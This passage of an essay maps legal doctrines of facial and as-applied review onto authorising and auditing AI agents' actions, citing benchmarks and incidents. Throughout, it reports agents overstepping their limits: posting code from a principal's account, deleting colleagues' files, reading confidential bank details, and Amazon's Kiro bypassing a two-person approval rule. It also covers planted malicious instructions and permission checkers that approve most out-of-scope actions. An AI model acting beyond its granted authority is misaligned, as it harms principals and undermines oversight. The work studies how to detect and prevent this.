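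Human reviewers can be much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who each received one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of prompts, which is consistent with people having stopped reading them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

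Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they made at most 18 decisions, each about an everyday action described in plain language. Even so, the model in Yan's automated condition referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved nearly half of them.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its programming agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method for four of those, which left three for the user to deal with. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to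 provide firm guarantees.

### What a check misses and what it costs

A policy check can test the form of a call much more easily than its purpose. If the invoice agent pays Bell Couriers $150 twice for the same delivery, both payments satisfy rule 3. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent cannot prevent harm done through calls the task legitimately needs.

Rules about consequences come closer to purpose, but software then has to work out what each tool does. Yan built a program that classifies tools from their descriptions, and tested how well it would enforce a user's ban on one type of action. The program failed to block 14% of the tools the ban covered and blocked 4% of the tools it did not cover. The experiment with users did not depend on this program.

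Zhou and Zhang note that a user may withdraw approval for a message while it waits in a queue to be sent. A check on the original call would not catch this, so the software has to check again just before sending the message.

Tight rules also stop work that the principal would have wanted. If the boss cared more about the deadline than about $50, a strict $100 limit would leave the firm worse off than overspending would. The firm could have ratified the $150 booking the next morning, but it cannot ratify a booking that the software blocked.

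The obvious remedy is to ask the user more often, but constant requests encourage people to grant too much. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. None of the 21 systems fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to a model that users could barely control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created a draft email without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval".

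### Combining blocking with later review

A principal can both block acts and review them afterwards. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six responses besides allowing or refusing a call. The software can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the call, postpone it until some condition is met, or roll back an effect that has already occurred. The design also records every decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Tallam takes this idea from Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of computer security, which advise that a system unable to prevent a breach should at least record it reliably. Tallam has tested the core of the design but not yet a complete system with a live agent.

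A firm could use the invoice policy in a similar way. The software would refuse payments to strangers, refer large ones to the manager and let small ones through, perhaps with a short delay for those the bank can still cancel, as Yan suggests for reversible actions. Since every payment passes through the check, the same program can log the invoice, the amount and the rule that allowed it. A reviewer needs this record to set aside or ratify a particular act.

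The double payment to Bell Couriers shows why the firm needs both. The check lets it through, and on Friday the manager finds two payments for one delivery in the log. By then the courier has the money, and the firm has to ask for it back.

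## Whether to review the grant of permission or each act under it

The manager who found the double payment to Bell Couriers could investigate whether the agent had authority to pay a second time for one delivery. Or she could consider whether the firm should have rule 3, which lets the agent pay a regular supplier up to $1,000 any number of times.

In US constitutional law, a facial challenge attacks a rule itself, and an as-applied challenge attacks one use of it. A criminal defendant who brings an as-applied challenge argues that the police or prosecutor acted unconstitutionally in that case, as Marquette University Law School explains, and usually does not contest the underlying statute or policy.

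### How much has to be wrong with a rule

In 1986 federal prosecutors charged Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, an alleged captain in it. A judge jailed both men before trial under a 1984 statute that allowed this if no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. Salerno and Cafaro argued that the statute was invalid as written, not that the judge had misapplied it to them, and an appeal court agreed.

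In United States v. Salerno (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that anyone who attacks a statute on its face must show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid".

The ruling depended very little on the two defendants. Justice Marshall complained in dissent that Cafaro had been out on bail for months because he had become an informant, and that Salerno had since received a 100-year sentence in another case.

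Rehnquist's sentence has had many critics. Justice Stevens, in *Janklow v. Planned Parenthood* (1996), called it a "rhetorical flourish" that went well beyond the settled principle that one unconstitutional application does not invalidate a whole statute. The law professor Dorf argued that the sentence does not describe how the court decides facial challenges.

The test has nevertheless spread to claims that a government agency exceeded its statutory power, which is the ordinary ultra vires question. In 2022 the federal firearms bureau extended its rules to kits of parts that buyers can readily turn into guns. Manufacturers and others argued that the Gun Control Act gave the bureau no power over any such kit. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) because the Act covered at least some kits. Someone who had never seen one of those kits before had assembled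 it into a pistol in 21 minutes. The court applied this demanding test only because the challengers had not disputed it. *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"*, by Yates and a co-author, reports that government lawyers soon asked judges in two other cases to apply the test.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, imagined a statute about motorcycles and a regulation that redefined "motorcycle" to include any motorized vehicle. The regulation would survive because some motorized vehicles are motorcycles, and almost no definition an agency wrote would be broad enough to fail.

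His objection is even stronger for AI agents, because nearly every standing permission covers something harmless. A permission to "run any database command" lets an agent count the rows in a table, so it would pass Salerno's test even though it also lets the agent erase the company's records.

The court applies a less demanding test when a law restricts speech. Under the First Amendment, such a law fails if the number of its unconstitutional applications is substantial compared with the number of legitimate ones. In 2021 Florida and Texas limited how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts, and the trade group NetChoice challenged both laws on their face. Two appeals courts reached opposite results, but both had considered little except main feeds such as Facebook's News Feed.

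In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. Justice Kagan wrote that a court must first determine everything a law covers, which here might include direct messages, Gmail's filters and customer reviews on Etsy. The court must then decide which applications are unconstitutional and weigh them against the rest. She also indicated that the Texas law was unlikely to survive as applied to the main feeds, so a challenge limited to those feeds might have been easier to win.

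Kagan's comparison suits agents better than Rehnquist's test, but it takes a lot of work to apply. She warned that facial claims often rest on speculation about what a law covers and how officials will enforce it. A company can reduce the guesswork by running its agent on practice tasks with a copy of the database and recording which commands it uses.

### How much to remove, and for whom

A New Hampshire law required doctors to notify a parent at least 48 hours before performing an abortion on a minor. It made an exception if the girl might otherwise die, but not for other medical emergencies. The state conceded that applying the law would be unconstitutional where it put girls' health at significant risk. The lower courts had blocked the law entirely. In *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court told them to consider blocking only the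 few unconstitutional applications. The Supreme Court overruled its main abortion precedents in 2022, but *Ayotte*'s reasoning about remedies doesn't depend on them.

Justice O'Connor gave three principles. A court should annul no more of the legislature's work than necessary, should not rewrite the law, and should ask whether the legislature would have preferred what is left to no law at all.

That last principle is useful when a manager wants to remove part of an agent's permission. Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to cancel orders and refund customers, and it has been refunding too much. If she removes only the power to refund, the agent can still cancel orders, but the customers won't get their money back. She would probably prefer to withdraw both powers until she has fixed the problem.

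The rule against rewriting permissions matters less when the manager reviews her own, since she can replace them anyway. It makes more sense for an outside auditor, or for a second model that reviews the first. Either could suspend a faulty permission, but if it could also write a new one, it would be granting authority that the manager never gave.

A reviewer who finds a rule invalid also has to decide who should benefit from that finding. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, depending on their parents' immigration status. Three trial courts blocked enforcement of the order against anyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that such universal injunctions probably exceed the trial courts' powers. It did not decide whether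 the president's order was lawful.

Justice Barrett wrote that courts may give complete relief to the people who sue, even if others benefit incidentally. If someone sues a neighbour over loud music at night, the court's only option is to order the neighbour to turn it down, which also helps everyone else on the street sleep. But only the person who sued can enforce the order.

The challengers argued that narrow relief would treat people in the same position differently and force many of them to sue. The government replied that when universal relief is available, its opponents need to win only once, while it must win every time. Barrett considered these arguments irrelevant because courts could not grant universal relief when Congress defined their powers in 1789. Challengers can still sue on behalf of a whole class, and Just Security discusses the class actions some of them filed.

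A company is not limited to the remedies courts could grant in 1789, so the practical arguments matter more. Suppose agents in sales, payroll and the warehouse all have the same database permission, and payroll complains that its agent can read too much. The company can narrow payroll's permission alone if each agent has its own login, but if they share one, the change affects all three. Changing only payroll's permission makes sense when the problem is specific to payroll. But if the permission is too broad as written, waiting for sales and the warehouse to complain would leave them exposed to a risk the company already knows about.

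### The case for not waiting

Courts usually prefer to wait for a concrete dispute, but often they don't wait. In *Facial Challenges*, Fallon (2020) argues that facial challenges are the norm among the U.S. Supreme Court's constitutional cases, though the court treated them as exceptional for decades.

The bar is lower in speech cases because a broad law can do harm before anyone enforces it. Someone who keeps quiet because of the law will never face prosecution, so no court will consider how it applied to them. An agent's permissions can have a similar effect. Employees who know that an agent can read every file may stop writing down sensitive information. The log would show nothing wrong, because the agent may never have opened those files.

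An unused permission is also a risk. An agent that has never deleted a table may still permanently delete one if it misreads a request or obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a document.

Some of the reasons for making facial challenges hard to win do not apply to a company. Kagan worried that such challenges "threaten to short circuit the democratic process" by stopping laws that officials might have carried out constitutionally. A manager who narrows her own agent's permission does not override a legislature, and she can quickly widen it again. Her main concern is misjudging what the agent will need. She should therefore be much more willing to reject a permission on its face than a court is to strike down a statute.

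### One permission under both kinds of review

Suppose a shop's agent may run any database command. Its two tasks are to count last month's late orders and to correct the address of a customer who has moved. Whether a command is within the agent's authority depends on the task, so each pairing of command and task is a separate case. The table shows the eight cases for four possible commands.

| Command | Counting late orders | Correcting an address |
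|---|---|---|
| Read the orders table | Within authority | Within authority |
| Read the salary table | Outside authority | Outside authority |
| Change that customer's address | Outside authority | Within authority |
| Delete the orders table | Outside authority | Outside authority |

Let P be the set of cases that the permission allows, G the cases in P that are within the agent's authority, and B the rest. Here P has eight members, G has three and B has five. The legal tests then become simple conditions:

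- As applied, a command is proper if its case belongs to G.
- Under Salerno's test, the permission is invalid on its face only if G is empty.
- Under Moody's test, the permission is invalid on its face if B is substantial in comparison with G.

The permission easily passes Salerno's test, since three cases are proper. It probably fails Moody's test, although the court has never said what ratio counts as substantial. Counting cases is also crude, because a real database accepts an endless variety of commands and some do far more damage than others. A reviewer should also consider how likely each case is and how much harm it would do, since one deletion of the orders table could outweigh a thousand correct reads of it.

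Ayotte suggests a better solution than scrapping the whole permission. Neither task requires the agent to read salaries or delete the orders table, so the shop can remove those two powers. Three of the four remaining cases are proper. In the other, the agent changes the customer's address when it is supposed to be counting late orders.

The shop can't prevent that fourth case by narrowing the standing permission further, because the agent needs the same command for its other task. The shop would have to issue a separate permission for each task or review the individual command. A policy check could review the command before it runs if the check also received the instruction and interpreted it correctly.

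A person reviewing the command later needs a log of what the agent did, the instruction it was following, and anything else it had been told. A colleague may have asked the agent, halfway through the count, to correct the address. With only a log of commands, the reviewer could not tell whether the change was authorised.

Facial review needs none of this, only the permission and a reasonable list of the agent's tasks, so the shop can do it before the agent starts work. But it will not reveal that the agent has typed the wrong street, since the agent must be able to change addresses. As-applied review can catch that mistake if the reviewer has the customer's letter, but a reviewer could correctly approve every command the agent ran for a year and never notice that the agent also had the power to delete the orders table.

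The deadline for challenging a permission should also differ from the deadline for challenging an act under it, as it does for shareholders after Moelis. An employee who never objected to an agent's permission should still be able to object when the agent uses it to open her salary record.

### Reviewing reasons and procedure

Courts often review decisions by agencies that know far more about the subject than the judges do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers what people who delegate AI policy decisions to AI systems can learn from this. Even if judges can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer, they can check whether it gave reasons and considered the whole record. The agency must give its actual reasons and can't invent better ones once someone sues. Caputo proposes similar requirements for AI systems and describes the analysis as preliminary.

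For the shop's agent, this would mean recording a reason before each important command. If it writes "changing the address because the customer has moved", a reviewer can look for the customer's letter. An explanation given only after someone complains is worth much less.

Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the model that approves its actions, but a company could still keep them for later investigations. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to examine a model's reasoning more directly than courts can examine an official's. That would help detect false reasons but would not show what the principal had allowed.

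Caputo also describes a limit on the grant itself. When Congress delegates power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Permission to run any database command contains no such principle. Limiting the permission to commands needed to answer questions about orders would supply one, and a reviewer could later check each command against it.

### When a reviewer may overrule the agent

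A reviewer can make things worse by replacing good decisions with bad ones. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested how much this depends on the reviewer's powers. In the main experiment, one model reviewed a choice among seven policies. The choice was supposed to be the policy that was best for a group as a whole, among those that kept within a limit protecting one member.

Ali applied two rules to the same reviewer answers. Under "broad override", the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under an "evidence gate", it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed, in figures that software could check, that the original choice broke the limit and the replacement did not. The reviewers were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each reviewed 96 choices that were already the best, 96 that broke the limit, and 96 that were permissible but could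 have been better.

With broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 best choices with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these mistakes without reducing the number of forbidden choices that the reviewers corrected to the best option. It also blocked improvements to permissible choices, but the reviewers had found the best option in only two of those cases with one model and six with the other.

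The gate's drawback was much larger in a second set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects within a budget. Among permissible choices that could have been better, the gate lowered the share that ended up as the best option by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral. As Ali acknowledges, the gate was bound to protect good choices and block optional improvements, so the experiment's contribution is to show how large these effects can be.

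Ali then let the reviewers choose explicitly between keeping a decision, replacing it and escalating it. Qwen kept all 48 of the best choices, but it also kept 19 of the 48 choices that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best choices. Neither model escalated any case. Leading models are far more capable than these two and would probably make fewer mistakes, but the results are a good reason to test a reviewer before giving it the power to overrule an agent.

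The evidence gate resembles ultra vires review. A court that hears a complaint about a parking charge decides whether the council had the power to impose it, not whether a lower charge would have been wiser. Ali's results support a similar restriction on AI reviewers where software can check the limit, as it can with a spending cap. That restriction is harder to apply to a request like Emily's, which software cannot check without interpreting the word "suggest".

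Ali reviewed only individual choices, so the experiment does not compare as-applied with facial review. It does show a limit of the gate, which Ali notes can "preserve the wrong objective very reliably" if the rule it enforces is incomplete. If the shop's rules fail to protect salary records, a reviewer who can apply only those rules would let the agent read the records every time. Someone has to review the rules themselves to find the omission.

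### Evidence that would favour one or the other

A company could learn which kind of review it needs more by checking, for each of its agents' past out-of-scope acts, whether a narrower standing permission could have stopped the act without preventing any legitimate task. If the answer is usually yes, as with the deletion of the orders table, facial review would prevent most of these acts. If most of the acts used commands that the agents needed for legitimate tasks, as with the change of address, the company would have to review acts individually. Researchers could sort the out-of-scope acts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark the same way.

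The choice also depends on how varied the agent's work is. If its practice runs use the same dozen commands every week, a narrow permission will rarely block a command the agent needs. If each new task requires different commands, people will keep widening the permission until it excludes very little, and reviewing individual acts becomes more important.

As-applied review also depends on accurate reviewers and complete records. A company can test both by asking reviewers to use only its logs to judge past acts that it knows were authorised or unauthorised. If they reject authorised acts as often as Ali's models replaced good choices under broad override, the company would do better to narrow the permission and stop reviewing each act within it.

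## Whether an agent's out-of-scope acts can be recognised

A reviewer who checks an agent's acts one at a time must be able to tell which were unauthorised. How hard that is depends partly on the kind of limit. A single log entry can prove a breach if a shop forbids its agent to open the salary table at all. But if the agent may open the table only to answer payroll questions, the log entry is the same whether or not the agent obeyed.

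### What a company cannot do and what it cannot properly do

English company law drew a similar distinction in Rolled Steel v British Steel, reported in 1986. A company called SSS owed money to a subsidiary of British Steel, and Mr Shenkman, a director of Rolled Steel, had personally guaranteed the debt. Rolled Steel then guaranteed SSS's debts and gave security for them, although it gained nothing by doing so. Its constitution allowed it to give guarantees, but the board's approval was defective because Shenkman had not declared his personal interest.

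The trial judge held that the guarantee was ultra vires and void, so even the shareholders could not validate it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Rolled Steel had the capacity to give guarantees, and giving one for a bad reason did not take that capacity away. Rolled Steel was still not bound by the guarantee, because British Steel's side knew too much about the irregularity to rely on the board's approval. Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson reserved the term "ultra vires" for things a company "cannot do at all", as opposed to things it "cannot properly do".

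The distinction matters most to outsiders who deal with the company. An act beyond the company's capacity is void whatever the other side knew, but when directors misuse a power the company does have, the result depends on whether the other side had notice. That seems fair, since a lender can read a list of the company's powers but usually can't find out why the directors used one.

Under Browne-Wilkinson's test, an AI agent's out-of-scope acts look more like misuse of its powers than incapacity, because the agent had the technical access to perform them. But a principal can still set either kind of limit within that access. Forbidding the agent to open certain records limits its powers, while forbidding it to open records for certain reasons limits how it may use those powers.

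### The officer and the licence plate

Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took a bribe to look up a licence plate in a database. He was entitled to run such searches for police work but not for money. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access" and which Amazon later used against Perplexity. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three (Mann, *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*).

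Justice Barrett read the statute as setting a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a given part of a computer system. She wrote that, on the government's reading, an employee could lawfully take information from "Folder Y" for a permitted purpose but commit a crime by taking the same information for a forbidden one. She also thought it implausible that Congress had made criminals of the millions of people who break computer-use policies, for example by using a pseudonym on Facebook.

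In Van Buren v. United States, Justice Barrett was interpreting a criminal statute, and her reasoning did not give Van Buren permission to sell database searches. The case is therefore weak evidence that limits of purpose are unworkable in general. A company deciding whether to cancel an agent's order is not sending anyone to prison, so it can enforce vaguer limits than a criminal court should.

The Ninth Circuit also read the same statute narrowly in August 2026, when it lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court reasoned that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's site, because the shopper's own browser sends the requests, and that Perplexity's assistant is only a tool. The court limited its ruling to that design, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. As in Van Buren, the decision depended on a fact that the parties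 could establish from how the computers worked.

### Why purpose is harder to check

Courts enforce limits of purpose when they have to. In Eclairs v JKX (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the directors of an oil and gas company had used a power in its articles for an improper purpose. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (2015) quotes the judgment's description of the test as "necessarily subjective", because it concerns the directors' state of mind. To establish this, a court can read the directors' emails and question the directors under oath. Van Buren's motive was easy to establish because someone had paid him.

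With an AI agent, the reviewer has the tool call, the instruction and perhaps the model's own explanation, which may be unreliable. The company can also run the agent again with the same files and a different instruction, a test that a court cannot apply to a human director. If an agent that opened the salary table while answering a payroll question also opens it when its task has nothing to do with pay, the payroll question was probably not its reason. Models vary from run to run, so the test would take many repetitions. It would also show only what tends to prompt the act, and the reviewer would still need to know what the principal had allowed.

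Whether an agent's act was out of scope can depend on records that neither the instruction nor the tool call contains. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) gave agents 100 office tasks, each in two versions of a simulated company. With two exceptions, the starting information was the same in both versions, but one record in the company differed, making the request authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. For example, an agent might be asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient, which was allowed only if the recipient had passed verification. A reviewer who saw only the request could not tell the two cases apart.

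A reviewer who checks only the agent's final decision could also miss a violation. Some agents opened the recipient's confidential bank details, which they had no authority to read, before discovering that verification had failed and correctly refusing to pay. Such premature reads made up 78.3% of the violations in the unauthorised versions, while only 9.3% were wrong decisions by agents that had gathered enough evidence. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of the pairs.

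A few of Zhao and Lin's tasks suggest a way to make purpose easier to check. In these tasks, an agent may not fetch personal details beyond those its stated purpose requires. Once someone has listed the required details, a reviewer can compare the list with the log without asking about the agent's reasons. This takes effort, because someone must write a list for every purpose.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

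Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, around what they call an authorization contract, which consists of the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of acts that the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the principal asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and acts out of scope if it posts on the forum from the principal's account. In the run the researchers describe, it did both, and the post included sensitive code.

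The researchers began with 44 real cases of agents overstepping, drawn from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then produced 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The 286 tasks cover ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare. The agent can finish every task within scope, but nothing blocks it from going outside. A simulated principal answers the agent's questions and refuses anything on the list.

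Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. Across these 24 configurations there were 6,864 runs, and 19.2% of them contained at least one listed out-of-scope act. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, both at high effort in the same harness. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 1,209 (19.1%) went out of scope, nearly the same rate as for all runs, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within scope.

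The researchers tested whether agents hold back from harmful acts by comparing 91 pairs of tasks in which the forbidden act caused direct harm in only one task of each pair. The rate of out-of-scope behaviour was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Harmless tasks like Emily's accounted for more than a third of all the out-of-scope behaviour.

In another 87 pairs, the agent faced either a planted malicious instruction or some ordinary pressure, such as a tempting shortcut or an urgent item next to its assigned one. Agents went out of scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack (p = 0.002). Developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the gap. A detector that searches for signs of an attack would miss many of the out-of-scope acts, because they occurred without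 one.

More reasoning made no overall difference to the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. None of the 12 combinations of model and harness changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Perhaps a model that has misread the limits of a request gains little from thinking longer about how to carry it out.

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing went out of scope in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and field. It does not prove that asking keeps agents in scope, since an agent may ask more often on tasks where it would have stayed in scope anyway. The simulated principal also knew exactly what it had forbidden and always refused it. Real people are more lenient, and Yan's rule-writers approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

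### A list of forbidden acts

A model judged all of these runs. To test it, a person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts, and the two agreed about authorisation in 97. This supports the 19.2% figure, but the model had a list of out-of-scope acts for each task, so it had to check only whether the agent had done a particular thing, such as posting on the forum. Someone reviewing a real agent has no such list and must notice acts that nobody anticipated.

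One of the three disagreements shows the difference. A principal asked an agent to send a booking agent the performance dates from the principal's show records. The listed out-of-scope act was sending the full export from the platform, including unreleased recordings and guest lists. The agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond a request for dates. The model classed the additions as harmless context that did not match the listed act. The disagreement was about what the request allowed, not about what the agent had sent.

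Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have missed other unauthorised acts, so the true rate on these tasks could be higher. The rate in everyday use could be much lower, because the tasks are based on cases in which an agent had already gone wrong.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also specified the violations in advance for its 500 programming scenarios. When 50 runs were labelled again, agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to open-ended detection by also flagging any file that an agent added or deleted without being asked, but this misses unanticipated acts that do not add or remove a file.

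*SNARE* found out-of-scope behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, close to AuthorizationBench's figure. The match is probably a coincidence, because the software was designed to favour scenarios that had already led the agent out of scope. The rate varied from 4.8% to 57.2% between combinations of agent and model. The OpenHands agent had the highest rate, although it had the lowest rates in *Overeager Coding Agents*, which tested it with different models. Such rates apply to a particular set of tests, so a company should not expect to see the same rates in its own logs.

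### When nobody has stated the limit

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the models that approve or block actions in three programming agents: Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key recorded which jobs, services and files each agent was allowed to act on, but the checking models did not see it.

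The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex, and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised ones. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised actions, but the samples were small, with 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

Most of the problems came from what the requests left out. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allowed the attempt.

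The 132 acts may not all have been unauthorised. A sensible employee would probably hesitate before deleting a colleague's files. But some of the rules limited the agent to one software component, and a new employee given the same request might well have broken them too. A court could find implied authority for some of those acts under agency law. A checker's "miss" on such an act may only mean that it failed to infer an unwritten rule.

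The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The share of out-of-scope actions approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked only 2% or 3% of authorised actions. The agents attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports that deleting the statement of scope from the prompts raised Claude Code's out-of-scope rate from zero to 17.1%.

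These results favour clear instructions, but Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so those sentences were complete and correct in a way that a busy manager's instructions rarely are.

Using a stronger model or providing more information did not reliably make up for a missing rule. In a common test with nine models, the checkers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when they were given only the request and the tool calls, and 62% when they were also given the tool results. Once the rule was explicit, adding the tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. For instance, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker needs an earlier search result to identify the job's owner. Anthropic withholds tool results from its checker to keep planted text from misleading it, and accepts that the checker then cannot determine whether the agent looked up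 a job number or invented it.

Codex rated both how well the user had authorised an action and how risky the action was. In one test with explicit rules, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. For 15 of those, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. Codex could have approved the deletions by Emily's agent for similar reasons, since the agent deleted only promotional emails.

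### Permissions that spread

Checking a single act can also miss a problem that developed over months. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 types of failure, which can overlap. In 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated for the task. In 44, a permission granted for one purpose gradually came to serve others, which the paper calls "overextension of delegated authority". Of these, 28 involved systems that worked largely on their own and 16 involved systems whose users took part at each step. The incidents come from public databases, so the counts do not measure how often such failures occur.

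Microsoft's Copilot gathered material from more than 20,000 code repositories while they were public, and could still return it after the owners had made them private. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems.

A reviewer who checked only whether Kiro's credentials were valid would have found nothing wrong. The useful questions were who had received the access, for what job, and whether that was the job being done. A company can make these questions much easier to answer by recording a purpose and an expiry date with each permission, so that old permissions are marked as expired. AuthorizationBench would reveal little about this kind of failure because it limits each run to five minutes.

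### What a detector's errors would mean

The error rates in this example are invented. A detector flags 90% of out-of-scope runs (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of in-scope runs unflagged (its specificity). If 192 of 1,000 runs are out of scope, as in AuthorizationBench, the detector finds about 173 of them, misses 19 and wrongly flags about 40 of the other 808. About four in five of its flags are correct.

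The other rows of the table apply published error rates to the same 1,000 runs. The studies measured those rates on single actions and on very different samples, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Detector | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 173 | 19 | 40 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, by Anthropic's own figures | 159 | 33 | 3 |
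| Claude Code's checker in Yang and colleagues' repeat test, limits unstated | 63 | 129 | 339 |
| The same checker, limits stated | 177 | 15 | 16 |

The two middle rows differ so much partly because their samples contain different kinds of authorised actions. Anthropic used its staff's ordinary tool calls, most of which were probably well within the agent's permissions. Yang and colleagues used tasks designed to be ambiguous. To find out how a detector will perform, a company should therefore test it on its own agents' work.

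The results also depend on how common out-of-scope acts are. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were out of scope, the detector in the invented example would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so roughly five flags in six would be false alarms. That rate would be intolerable if each flag made an order void, because suppliers would lose valid contracts, but it might be acceptable if flagged orders only went to a person who could cancel them.

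Developers can also trade one kind of error for the other. The quick first stage of Anthropic's two-stage checker misses 6.6% of overreaching actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic needs few false alarms because each one interrupts the agent's work. A firm that reviews its logs weekly could choose the more sensitive setting, since a false alarm would take only a few minutes of someone's time.

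### A study that would settle the question

Researchers would need to start with a random sample of real agents' work over several months, including tasks in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Each record should contain the instruction, any standing rules, every tool call and what the tools returned. The researchers should not list the forbidden acts in advance.

The principals would then mark any act they had not authorised. They should do this before learning how the act turned out, because people may forgive an unauthorised purchase that proved to be a bargain. At least two independent reviewers and the detectors would mark the same records, without access to anyone else's answers. The researchers could also plant some unauthorised acts to estimate how many such acts everyone misses.

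The sample would have to be large. If 1% of runs were out of scope, 10,000 runs would contain about 100 out-of-scope runs. A detector that found 90 of them would have an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The researchers should report separate results for forbidden records, forbidden purposes and permissions that remained after the job they were granted for had ended. If the human reviewers agreed with the principals about forbidden purposes, and the detectors did nearly as well, a company could reasonably let its agents work under such limits and cancel the acts that broke them. If the human reviewers often disagreed with the principals, a better detector would not solve the problem, and the company would have to write down more precisely what its agents may do.

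## Whether software can undo what an agent has done

When an agent moves money or deletes records without authority, the principal will usually want the effects reversed, whatever the law calls the act. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their methods are very reliable for changes inside a single database but much weaker for most other things an agent can do.

### Transactions

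A bank that moves $100 from one account to another has to change two balances. If its computer crashes after the first change, the money has left one account without reaching the other. To prevent this, the bank's database groups the two changes into a transaction. If both succeed, the transaction commits and the changes become permanent. If either fails, the transaction aborts and the database restores both original balances.

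The database can do this because it keeps a log of the old and new values of everything it changes. To abort a transaction, it works backwards through the log and restores each old value. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance.

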